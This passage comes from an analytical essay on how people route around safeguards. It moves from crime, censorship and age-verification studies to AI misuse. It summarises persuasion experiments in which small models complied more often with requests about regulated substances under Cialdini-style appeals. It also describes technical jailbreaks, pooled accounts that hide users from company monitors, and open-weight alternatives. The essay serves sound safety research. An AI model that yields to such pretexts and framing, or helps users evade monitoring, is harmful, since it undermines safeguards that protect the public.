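The 26% is how often inspections found any sign of displacement, not an estimate of *s*, so an inspection in which a few burglars moved counts as much as one in which they all did. Displacement can also be too thinly spread to notice. If new locks on one estate push 50 burglaries a year into a city that already has 5,000, the city's total rises by 1%, which is easily lost in normal yearly variation. A later review, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, covered 43 studies of measures applied to larger areas and found that displacement was not common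 there either.

Hijackers seem to have been more adaptable. American airports installed metal detectors in 1973. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, used quarterly figures from 1968 to 1988 to examine how different kinds of terrorist attack rose and fell together and how they changed after new government policies. After the detectors arrived, hijackings fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and "barricade missions", in which attackers hold hostages in a building, increased. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* describes the substitution as one to one, with fewer hijackings but no change in the total number of terrorist incidents.

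That puts *s* × *r* at about 1 if we count incidents. If we count harm, it could be lower, because a hijacker may take a hundred hostages and a kidnapper only one, or higher, because an assassin sets out to kill. The evidence also comes from historical trends rather than an experiment. A summary of a systematic review by Public Safety Canada found almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures and said only that the detectors "may" have displaced attacks.

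A burglar who knows one neighbourhood well may not want to work in another. A terrorist group that wants publicity or the release of prisoners can get either through several kinds of hostage-taking. Payment card thieves also have an easy alternative, because a chip makes a card hard to copy for use in a shop but doesn't stop someone typing a stolen number into a website.

### Students who ignored a free tool

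Controls on information resemble AI safeguards more closely than locks do, because people can get around them from a keyboard, often within minutes. China's Great Firewall blocks many foreign websites, but people can still reach them through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides the user's location by sending traffic through a computer elsewhere.

Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, found that free access to the uncensored internet did not, by itself, lead students in Beijing to seek out politically sensitive information. They recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two universities, 331 of whom already had a way past the firewall, and offered two-thirds of the rest a free 18-month subscription to one of the best tools for getting past it. The tool normally cost $25 a month, took less than a minute to set up and then ran automatically.

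Among students who received the firewall tool and no further encouragement, only 53% activated it, even after six reminders. By contrast, 86% of students who won a free account with a video service activated it within a week, so the students were not simply ignoring the researchers' messages. About 14% of those who activated the firewall tool soon stopped using it. Active users spent 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, about half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, but fewer than 5% regularly read foreign news.

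Chen and Yang also encouraged some students to read the Chinese edition of the New York Times, which the firewall blocks. Newsletters describing foreign news sites had little effect, but quizzes that paid $2.50 for answers from the newspaper's front page had a large effect, and students kept reading after the payments ended. About 23% of these newly exposed students later paid to keep their access. This suggests that they had underestimated what they were missing and that fear was not the main thing holding them back.

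But the firewall had blocked the newspaper before these students could form a habit of reading it. The experiment therefore measures how many people use an open route when they have no strong wish for what it leads to, rather than how many look for a new route after losing one they were using.

### The day China blocked Instagram

China blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, collected public posts that users had tagged with a location in mainland China. After the block, users there needed a VPN or a similar tool to post. The number of people posting each day in the sample fell from 6,368 to 3,376, so about 53% kept posting.

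Some of the Instagram users who stayed already had a VPN and had never lost access. Earlier estimates suggested that 3–15% of Chinese internet users evaded the firewall. If the same was true of Instagram users, and all of those with a VPN stayed, then between 45% and 52% of the people who lost access regained it. Many seem to have done so immediately. One VPN app rose from 1,229th to sixth in China's iPhone download rankings overnight.

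About half of the Beijing students wouldn't spend a minute setting up a free tool, while about half of the Instagram users found and installed one themselves. The Instagram users had friends and followers to lose, and those who received the most likes and comments before the block were more likely to stay on Instagram.

A VPN bought to reach Instagram also gives access to every other blocked website, which Hobbs and Roberts call a gateway effect. On the day China blocked Instagram, new Twitter accounts from China rose by more than 600%, even though Twitter had been blocked since 2009. These new users mostly followed entertainers and sports stars, but by their second day they were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as established users. Blocked political pages on Chinese-language Wikipedia received about 160,000 extra views.

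For the censors, a gateway effect raises *r*. With *s* at 0.53, the block would have backfired if each person who stayed did more than 1.9 times as much of what the government wanted to prevent. Nobody has measured that, and Hobbs and Roberts don't argue that censorship usually backfires. They expect gateway effects mainly when a block is sudden, the blocked service is hard to replace and people are unlikely to be punished for evading the block. China slowed Google for years before blocking it outright in 2014, which they suggest may have been an attempt to wean users off it.

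### Age checks on adult websites

Since 2023, twenty-five American states have required pornographic websites to verify that visitors are adults. Pornhub, the largest, responded by blocking everyone in most of these states, while its two biggest rivals ignored the laws. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) followed the browsing of about 550,000 devices from 2022 to 2024 and compared states where Pornhub had shut down with states where it had not.

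The browsing records included visits made through a VPN, and the researchers knew roughly where each device's owner lived. They could therefore treat continued time on Pornhub in a blocked state as a sign of VPN use, although they did not observe the VPNs directly. For the 25 most popular adult sites, they divided up the time people had spent before the restrictions as follows:

| What happened to the time | Share of all time | Share of time on sites that restricted access |
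|---|---|---|
| It was already on sites that ignored the laws | 49% | – |
| It stayed on restricted sites, mostly through VPNs | 31% | 59% |
| It moved to sites that ignored the laws | 10% | 21% |
| It stopped | 10% | 21% |

Measured in time, *s* × *r* was therefore about 0.8 for the sites that restricted access, and the net reduction was about 21%. Time on all 25 sites fell by only about 10%, because half of it was spent on sites where nothing had changed. In general, if a safeguard covers a share *c* of the harm, the total falls by *c* × (1 − *s* × *r*), which here is 0.51 × 0.21.

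These figures can't separate *s* from *r*. The result would be the same if 79% of people carried on as before and the rest stopped, or if everyone carried on but spent 21% less time. Hours are also only a stand-in for harm, and the panel contained only adults, although the laws are meant to protect children.

Brown and colleagues found two conflicting clues about how teenagers responded to the block. People aged 18 to 24 cut back less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of their viewing continued through VPNs. But viewing fell more on computers in homes with children than in homes without, possibly because some viewers were children who couldn't get round the block.

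The evidence is clearer on where people went. Of the time that shifted to other sites, nearly all went to Pornhub's two big rivals, and the researchers found no meaningful move to obscure sites. That should ease the common worry that people who lose access to a mainstream service will end up somewhere much worse.

Search data can make displacement look larger than it is. Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, found that searches for VPNs rose by 23.6% after age-verification laws. An earlier version of their paper, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, reports that within three months searches for the main compliant site fell by 51% and searches for a non-compliant one rose by 48.1%. These last two percentages have different bases, so their similar size doesn't mean that almost everyone moved from one site to the other. If the first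 site started with 200 searches and the second with 100, the first would have lost 102 and the second gained 48.

### Australia's under-16s

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required ten large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Children who keep their accounts face no penalty. *Why Bans Fail* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 507 teenagers in March and April 2026. In the previous week, 63.8% of those aged 14 and 15 had used a platform covered by the ban, compared with 87.1% of those aged 16 to 18. The paper estimates that about 27% of the younger group were complying, assuming they would otherwise have used the platforms at the same rate as the older group.

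The other 73% had not necessarily found a way round the ban, since about 64% of the 14- and 15-year-olds had never had an account removed. *Early days, early insights* (2026), a report from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, found that the share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account had fallen from 52.4% to 42.1% after three months. Half of those who still had one said that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Those children had not been blocked, so counting them in *s* would mistake poor enforcement for displacement.

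Teenagers who did need a workaround mostly lied about their age or used a family member's account. In the survey by Bursztyn and colleagues, the most common methods were lying about age when a platform asked (57%), signing up with a false birthdate (44%) and using the account of a parent or older sibling (42%). VPNs came last at 30%. Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, followed 408 adolescents and found that 15–19% used fake accounts and 6–11% used a private browser. Very few of them reported using a VPN, according to Engadget's *Australia's social media ban may not be that effective, study finds*. Bursztyn and colleagues asked about methods that teenagers had used or observed, which may explain their higher figure for VPNs.

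Barnes and colleagues also compared adolescents just under and just over 16, and found no clear difference in how much the two groups used social media. But they had planned the study to detect a gap of 45 percentage points in daily use, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect.

The Max Planck Society's *Social media* reports that estimated compliance among 14- and 15-year-olds dropped quickly, from 27% to 6% by June. Half of the teenagers said they had left at least one banned platform but returned when they saw that most others were still using it. An estimate of *s* from the first weeks of a restriction can therefore be too low. In the American data, by contrast, the pattern settled within about a week and changed little over the two months that the researchers followed it.

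Friends may explain part of the difference, because a social network is of little use to someone whose friends have left it. Among Australian 14- and 15-year-olds who thought none of their five closest friends still used a banned platform, 15% used one themselves, compared with 86% of those who thought all five did. Teenagers also choose friends like themselves, so the gap overstates how much they influence one another.

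eSafety found some movement to other services too. The share of children using Pinterest rose from 16.6% to 21.8%, and children reported using messaging platforms and online games more often. There was no comparison group, so some of this might have happened anyway. The share of parents who didn't know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. If parents' attention protects children, a child who carries on in secret may be worse off than before, which would raise *r*.

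### What makes people more likely to carry on

A strong motive can raise *s* even when the block stays the same. *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) found that more people got past the firewall during the pandemic, when they badly wanted news. Habit can have a similar effect. Hobbs and Roberts cite an estimate that Americans under Prohibition drank 60–70% as much alcohol as before. On that estimate, drinking fell by 30–40%, but harm would have fallen by less if illegal liquor was more dangerous.

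Convenient substitutes also make people more likely to move, but the effect on harm depends on what the substitute provides. Pornhub's rivals offered much the same material, so moving to them defeated the purpose of the law. Chinese social networks such as Weibo let people chat and follow celebrities without the political content the government wants to keep out. Someone who settles for Weibo has taken another route, but for the censors *r* is close to zero. A good substitute can also reduce technical evasion, because fewer people need a VPN.

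People who already have skill and resources can take a new route more easily. The Beijing students who had their own tools before the experiment came from richer and better-connected families, and those who actively used the free tool tended to have better English and more experience abroad. But the Instagram block shows that this kind of skill can spread in a day when an app handles the difficult part. The skill also lasts, since someone who has installed a VPN to get past one block has little left to learn before the next.

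The high values of *s* in these studies, however, come from places where evasion carried almost no risk, and *s* might be lower where people had something to lose. Only 22% of the Australian teenagers covered by the ban thought that breaking it had personal consequences, and Chinese users in 2014 faced no penalty for using a VPN.

These influences vary from person to person, which matters if the people most likely to carry on are also the ones who do the most harm. Suppose a safeguard blocks 100 people. Ninety-five of them would each do one unit of harm and the other five would each do 19, for a total of 190 units. If a fifth of the 95 and all of the five take another route, and each does as much harm as before, then 24 people carry on and do 114 units of harm, or 60% of the original total.

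The 24 people out of 100 who carry on still cause 114 of the original 190 units of harm, 19 from the larger group and 95 from the smaller, so the true net reduction is 40%. For the formula to give this result with *r* = 1, *s* has to be the share of the original harm that came from those people, which is 60% here. Using their share of the population instead (*s* = 0.24) gives a reduction of 76%.

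## Do defences against verbal manipulation push capable users to technical bypasses?

Training a model to resist false pretexts and flattery blocks the easiest way around its safeguards. Some of the people this stops could switch to encoded inputs, disguised accounts or another model. If those people cause most of the harm, the training hinders amateurs but does little to reduce harm overall.

If this hypothesis is right, then as verbal bypasses stop working, users with technical skill will move to technical bypasses or other models, less skilled users will give up, and total misuse will barely fall. Any of these predictions could be wrong. Skilled users might give up too, or they might already have been using technical methods before the defences improved. Beginners might follow the experts by buying access or downloading a model whose refusals someone else has removed.

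The last prediction also requires that beginners caused little of the harm. If they caused most of it, a defence that made them give up would succeed even if every skilled user carried on.

A rise in the technical share of successful bypasses would not by itself show that users had switched to technical methods. Suppose 100 verbal and 10 technical bypasses succeed each week. The company then improves its model so that only five verbal bypasses succeed, while the number of technical ones stays at 10. The technical share rises from 9% to 67%, although nobody has changed method.

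### The Pennsylvania persuasion experiments

All of this assumes that verbal bypasses are ceasing to work. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven principles of influence that the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author, had described in people also work on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. In 28,000 conversations, the researchers asked the model either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted substance. For each principle, they compared a prompt that used it with a similar one that didn't. The model complied 33% of the time without persuasion and 72% of the time with it.

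Half of this experiment tested a safeguard that hardly mattered, because a model that calls someone a jerk at their own request harms nobody. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), the update, dropped the insults. It tested whether Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which all reason before they answer, would help make six regulated substances. It ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, persuasion principle and prompt type, or 126,000 in total. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

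| Principle | Compliance without it | Compliance with it | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment (consistency with an earlier answer) | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Unity (a shared identity) | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| Social proof (what other people do) | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Scarcity (a shortage of time) | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Liking (praise) | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity (returning a favour) | 24% | 31% | 7 |

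Meincke and colleagues warn against reading these figures as a ranking, because the effects varied a lot with the wording of each appeal. Commitment alone accounted for about a third of the total gain. Even so, compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant.

In the column without persuasion, compliance ranged from 19% to 57%, even though none of those prompts used the principle under test. Incidental differences in how the researchers framed the request therefore changed compliance by up to 38 points, more than twice the average effect of persuasion. Someone who knows no psychology might stumble on a version that works by rewording a refused request several times.

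The rates don't carry over to other requests. The researchers used a pilot to choose substances that the models neither always refused nor always helped with. They needed to, since persuasion can't raise a rate that is already 100%, but it means that the 35% is partly a product of the selection. Persuasion nearly doubled the odds of compliance. If it did the same for a request that a model answers once in 1,000 tries, the rate would rise to about 1.9 in 1,000, though nobody has shown that persuasion would have even that much effect on such a request.

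The definition of compliance was also broad. Dolan (2026) reports in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* that the rates count conversations in which the models complied "in some capacity". A partial answer might name the chemicals but leave out the quantities or temperatures, so a person who wanted a working procedure would have succeeded less often than these rates suggest.

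Lennart Meincke said in Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards* that people can get past protections "with basic persuasion techniques". The experiments support this for the three models tested, which are among their makers' smaller and cheaper ones. The researchers wrote the prompts themselves, so the experiments don't show how many users would think of these appeals.

Larger models can also be talked out of refusing. *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) showed that one frontier-class model could persuade others to write essays that they refused to write when asked directly. The government testers who got attack plans from four leading chatbots in spring 2026 needed only common techniques. On many topics, then, verbal bypass still works well enough that few people have a reason to switch to technical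 bypasses. The hypothesis can be tested only where verbal bypass no longer works well, which for now means a few subjects that companies guard with their strongest classifiers, such as biological weapons.

### Better persuasion as an alternative

The gain from persuasion was about 39 points in the first experiment and 16 in the second. Meincke and colleagues regard reasoning models as more resistant, but the second experiment used different models and different requests, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure how much models have improved.

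Their experience of running the tests is more informative. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that newer models resist a persuasion tactic when they detect it, and "compliance rates plummet". The researchers, who were capable users, responded with a harder verbal approach, making their appeals less conspicuous.

The researchers were studying persuasion, so a technical bypass would have been no use to them, whereas a criminal could use either method. But a person who is good with words and poor with computers would probably react as the researchers did. The hypothesis overlooks such people because it treats capable users as technical ones. For example, a chemist who can no longer pass as a student might instead tell the model that they are a chemist.

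If this is common, getting past a defence that catches crude flattery would depend more on lying well or knowing the subject than on programming skill. Somebody with years of laboratory training might get through while a competent programmer gave up, which is worrying for a safeguard against biological weapons.

### Signs of movement

The disguised and pooled accounts that Google reported in May 2026 look like the predicted move to technical methods. Google describes the trade in these accounts as a way around both safety guardrails and billing limits. Attackers cycle through accounts to exploit free trials, and account-pooling software can hide one person's pattern of use from a company's monitors.

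But attackers would still want such accounts even if the model never refused them. The accounts save money, make the user harder to identify and make a ban less disruptive. One group that Google tracked sent Gemini thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse software flaws, and anyone working at that scale has to worry about usage limits.

State-backed hackers in the same report still used simple pretexts on Gemini. A pretext gets the model to answer, and a spare account lets the user carry on after a ban, so the two methods work together. If pretexts stopped working, a pool of accounts would be less useful unless its owner had another way past the refusals. The growth of the account trade could even be a sign that verbal bypasses still work.

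People who attack safeguards for money or as a profession do seem to use mostly technical methods. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gathered 28 jailbreaks, largely from bounty hunters and expert red teams, and most of the jailbreaks were technical.

This may reflect who was invited. Red teams employ people with technical skills, and a bounty for a universal jailbreak rewards a method that works on any question. Zhu and colleagues also needed jailbreaks they could apply mechanically to hundreds of test questions, which would tend to exclude a conversation tailored to one request. We also don't know whether the people who submitted the jailbreaks had tried persuasion first, so we can't tell whether they switched to technical methods or started with them.

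Anthropic's record of misuse hints that malicious users may instead switch to a less guarded model from the same company. Of its cases from December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic found only one, a case of distillation, that involved the more heavily guarded Fable or Mythos models. The others involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Malicious users may have tried Fable, failed and settled for Opus. If so, the safeguards reduced harm only to the extent that Opus was less useful to them than Fable.

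More ordinary explanations are also possible. Fable became available only in June 2026, late in the period, and Anthropic suspended it for part of the remaining time. Attackers with a working routine on Opus may have seen no need to change. Others may have used Fable without being noticed. To distinguish between these explanations, Anthropic would need to know how many of the accounts it caught on Opus had first been blocked on Fable.

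### What a technical bypass costs

Someone considering a switch from verbal manipulation to a technical bypass has to weigh the time and skill it takes, the quality of the answers and the risk of exposure. The one high-risk bypass of Anthropic's final classifier design took 30 hours, and most people who spent that long would have found nothing.

The skill barrier is harder to measure because a person may have the wrong kind of skill. A virologist who used to get past safeguards with plausible pretexts would have to learn to program, find a partner who might talk to the police, or pay a reseller who might cheat them.

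Poor answers used to be a bigger drawback of jailbreaking. Zhu and colleagues found that more capable models tend to lose less of their ability when jailbroken, so companies can't rely on poor answers to deter people.

The risk of detection depends on the method. Automated search may need thousands of attempts, each of which is another chance to be detected, while a pretext that works the first time leaves only one ordinary-looking conversation. Disguised accounts reduce the risk but also leave traces, and Google suggests that AI companies look for the network signals of services that pool such accounts.

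In an invented example, a project is worth $10,000 to a criminal who can use a leading guarded model freely. A technical bypass preserves 95% of that value. It takes an expert 30 hours and a beginner 300, with time worth $50 an hour, and the risk of losing accounts or being caught is equivalent to another $300 in costs. The bypass therefore leaves the expert $7,700 better off and the beginner $5,800 worse off. Either could instead spend $200 setting up an open-weight model, which is less capable but which no company monitors.

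| Share of the project's value that the open-weight model preserves | Gain from switching | Expert's best choice | Beginner's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $7,800 | Switch | Switch |
| 50% | $4,800 | Technical bypass | Switch |
| 1% | −$100 | Technical bypass | Give up |

Only the last row matches the hypothesis, with experts moving to a technical bypass and beginners giving up. In the first row, nobody uses a bypass because switching to an open-weight model is easier and nearly as good. In the middle row, the beginner continues with a worse tool. A technical barrier therefore makes beginners give up only if the open-weight alternative is nearly useless for their purpose.

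Repeated use makes the bypass the better choice for the expert. Over ten projects, reusing one bypass gains the expert $90,500, compared with $79,800 from an open-weight model that preserves 80% of the value. If the company repairs the weakness after every project, the expert has to spend 30 hours each time and gains only $77,000, so the open-weight model becomes the better choice. Fast repairs would then reduce technical bypasses on the guarded model, and the company might count this as a success even though the expert would still get 80% of the value from the open-weight model.

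### How far behind open-weight models are

In late 2026 the open-weight alternative was fairly good. Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity higher, at six to seven months, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

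The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had made a similar estimate in the summer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

As the capability gap narrows, users who switch to open-weight models give up less. These models are also much cheaper to run, according to The Decoder. Users don't need to remove the refusals from some of them. The Decoder reports that when British and American government testers tried Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3, its safeguards did not block work on exploits or offensive cyber operations.

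Waiting is also a realistic choice when open-weight models are only a few months behind the newest guarded models. A criminal who wants something that only the newest guarded model can do might spend 30 hours trying to get past its classifiers, or might do other work until an open-weight model can do it. Few people would wait five years, but a three-month delay is shorter than the time many people take to plan a project.

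But when progress is fast, a gap of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. Suppose the length of the longest job that models can finish doubles every four months. A model three months behind could then manage jobs about 59% as long as the leader's, and one six and a half months behind only about 32%. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found that the model performed significantly below the newest models on cyber tasks, and The Decoder adds that it could not manage the hardest stages of exploit development.

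How much this matters depends on the task. An old model can already write a convincing fraudulent email, so a better model's refusal to write one prevents little. But when a project became possible only last month, the guarded models are for a while the only ones that can do it. The safeguard is mostly valuable during that interval, which defenders can use to fix flaws. If a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws and defenders fix 150 a month, a lead of three months leaves 550 of them open when attackers get an equivalent tool, while a lead of six and a half months leaves 25.

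Some attackers steal keys or buy accounts for closed models, which suggests that they don't regard open-weight models as perfect substitutes. Stolen access also appeals to them because the victim pays the bill and they don't need expensive hardware. Still, the rising prices for stolen accounts would be hard to explain if a free model did everything attackers wanted.

### Is it worth sorting users by skill?

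Someone who thinks hardening is mostly futile could argue that the people it doesn't stop are the ones to worry about. Professional criminals and state-backed groups have time, money and colleagues, and can justify the effort of a bypass by using it against many victims. Open-weight models then give beginners much the same abilities a few months later. Meanwhile, refusing more requests to stop liars risks turning away honest users too.

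Recent open-weight models give this argument some support. Lawfare describes an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026, only a month or two after the closed models the evaluators compared it with. It was competitive with them on structured cybersecurity tasks but worse at finding and exploiting flaws. Lawfare adds that vulnerability researchers are getting better at using open-weight models to find bugs. Experts can make up for some of a model's weaknesses with their own knowledge, so the users a company most wants to stop may lose the least by switching to an open-weight model.

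The case for hardening rests on the difference between technical skill and harmfulness. If the two were unrelated, a barrier that made 90% of malicious users give up would prevent about 90% of the harm, even if the other 10% got through easily. The barrier would achieve little only if the harm were concentrated among skilled users. That is plausible for espionage but much less so for harassment or fake sexual images, where a person with no technical ability can do serious damage.

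Sorting may also make the remaining attackers easier to find. For example, if 500 malicious users relied on professional-sounding pretexts and 20,000 honest professionals sent similar requests, an investigator would have 20,500 accounts to examine, of which about 2.4% would be malicious. If better defences left only 100 of the malicious users, and they turned to methods that only 200 honest people used, mostly hobbyists, the investigator would have 300 accounts to examine, and a third would be malicious.

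This advantage disappears if the 100 leave for open-weight models, where the company can't see them. The same hardening could therefore improve detection in one field and ruin it in another, depending on whether the guarded model is still worth the effort of bypassing. With a gap of only about three months between guarded and open-weight models, a company would be unwise to assume that the people it no longer sees have stopped.

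Both arguments can be right about different kinds of misuse. If open-weight models are already good enough for the misuse in question, hardening one company's model mainly changes which model people use. Otherwise, hardening can delay misuse and discourage people who lack the skill or patience for more difficult methods, even if it never stops the best attackers.

### Following people after a block

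To find out who switches to technical bypasses, researchers would have to follow the same people before and after a defence blocked a verbal method. A company could introduce a stronger defence for a random half of its accounts a few weeks before the rest. It would need to rate users' technical skill from their earlier activity, because calling people skilled if they persisted would make the hypothesis true by definition. If the hypothesis is right, technical attempts should rise among skilled users who have the new defence and stay the same among those who don't yet have it.

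One company's records would give only a wide range for how many users take another route. Suppose the new defence blocks the verbal bypasses that 1,000 accounts had relied on. Over the next month, 150 try technical methods, 250 keep rewording their requests without success and 600 become inactive. The company can't tell whether the inactive users gave up, opened new accounts or went to a competitor, so the share who took another route could be anywhere from 15% to 75%.

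The minimum would rise to 39% if several companies could match accounts without revealing identities to one another and found 240 of the silent users on other services. The other 360 might have given up or be running a model at home. Matching payment details or phone numbers would also miss people who use stolen accounts, and these people are probably among the most capable. Any such scheme would have to protect the many honest users whose requests the new defence had blocked by mistake.

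A paid experiment could show some of what the companies can't see. Researchers could measure volunteers' skill with words and with code, then ask them to obtain harmless information that a model had been set up to withhold. They would let persuasion work for half the volunteers and block it for the others, then offer everyone a technical route and a weaker model without safeguards. By varying how much weaker that model was, they could find the point at which people stopped switching to it and either tried something technical or gave up. Volunteers trying to win a prize would not behave exactly like criminals, but the researchers could observe every route they took.

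## Which users should a safeguard be designed to stop?

How much harm a safeguard prevents depends on which malicious users it stops. A company can compare kinds of user by sorting them into groups, working out

malicious users × chance of bypass × harm AI adds per user

for each group, and adding up the results.

The last factor is uplift, the additional harm that AI enables. A terrorist who would succeed equally well without AI is dangerous but adds nothing to this total. The first factor excludes hobbyists who get past safeguards for fun, however skilled they are.

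### One defence, two populations

Suppose 1,000 novices and 50 skilled users want to do harm, and AI adds one unit of harm for each novice who gets past its safeguards. The company then strengthens the safeguards, which cuts the novices' chance of getting past them from 90% to 10% and the skilled users' chance from 95% to 60%.

| Harm AI adds per skilled user | Total before hardening | Total after hardening | Total if novices return to 60% |
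|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 924 | 115 | 615 |
| 20 | 1,850 | 700 | 1,200 |

Hardening the safeguard prevents 88% of the harm if AI helps skilled users only a little, but 62% if it helps them a lot. A company that tracked only the average bypass rate would see it fall from 90% to 12% in both cases, and might conclude that it had prevented 86% of the harm.

The last column shows what happens if one skilled user publishes a bypass and the novices' success rate returns to 60%. This adds 500 units of harm whether skilled users add 0.5 units each or 20. It undoes 62% of the improvement in the first case and 43% in the second.

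The company also has to decide what to improve next. Halving the novices' new bypass rate, from 10% to 5%, would prevent 50 units of harm. Halving the skilled users' rate, from 60% to 30%, would prevent 7.5 or 300 units, depending on how much harm AI adds for each skilled user. If the two improvements cost the same, the company should work on the skilled users if AI adds more than about 3.3 times as much harm for each of them as for a novice. The company can't learn that ratio from tests of how often people get past a safeguard.

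### Novices in the laboratory

The largest laboratory test of how much AI helps beginners took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

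The trial used AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all running without safety classifiers. It therefore measured how much AI helps novices when no classifiers are in place, and did not test whether novices can get past them.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, but this difference was just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

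These results are evidence against a very large effect, but not against a smaller one that would still be useful. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

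Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that they struggled with the hands-on work. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that bad advice from the AI models was also to blame. With colleagues at the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, they examined the chat records and lab notebooks from a task that involved joining pieces of DNA.

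The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, but the notebooks showed that only 29 of them had used a combination and a method that could have worked. Many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Twelve people completed the task, which is 41% of the 29 but only 21% of the 56. The lower rate had made a lack of manual skill look like the main obstacle.

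If all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task. That estimate may be too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at the practical work. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so the trial is a poor guide to what a novice could do with a current model.

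### What experts gain

Experts are harder to study than novices. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that expert teams are harder to recruit, and that success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure. The evidence on experts in biology therefore comes mostly from written plans and experts' own ratings.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial in which PhD biologists with no weapons background had 16 hours to write a full protocol for producing a difficult virus. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, each enough to ruin the procedure. Twelve biologists who used a version of Claude Mythos Preview without safeguards averaged 4.3 critical failures, and ten who used Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The Mythos group did significantly better than six biologists who had only the internet, but nobody wrote a complete protocol.

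Mythos Preview also attempted the task five times alone and averaged 4.0 critical failures, so the biologists seem to have added little to what the model could write by itself. If so, a user's expertise may matter less for drafting a plan than for noticing its mistakes and carrying it out.

Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to rate how much the model helped. The median rating was 2 out of 4, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Several thought it helped most where the user knew least, but one warned that people are bad at spotting errors outside their own field. In tests of Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward.

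Users with more training than novices but less than specialists may gain the most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that users with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. It argues that specialists mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting.

A small exercise in Anthropic's September tests gives this some support. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in language models, planned how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. The two teams with relevant specialists scored slightly higher than the three with general microbiologists, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart. Every team used the model, so the exercise can't show how much the model helped either group.

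In cybersecurity, skill with AI can partly make up for a lack of security knowledge. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 people in a 24-hour university hacking contest. People who knew a lot about both security and AI generally scored highest, but those with little security knowledge and plenty of AI experience also did well. People with intermediate security knowledge and little AI experience solved few challenges. Only three participants counted as security experts, and the study had no comparison group without AI.

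Tang and colleagues also ran AI agents on the same challenges without human partners. The best agent earned enough points for second place, at a cost of about $96. Someone who can set up such an agent may not need much hacking skill.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) compares nine kinds of cyberattack, estimating for each the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage. AI available at the time raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine, but neither low-level nor high-level attackers consistently benefited more. Human experts estimated AI's effect for only one kind of attack, and language models playing experts did so for the rest. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

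### From testers' hours to an estimate of risk

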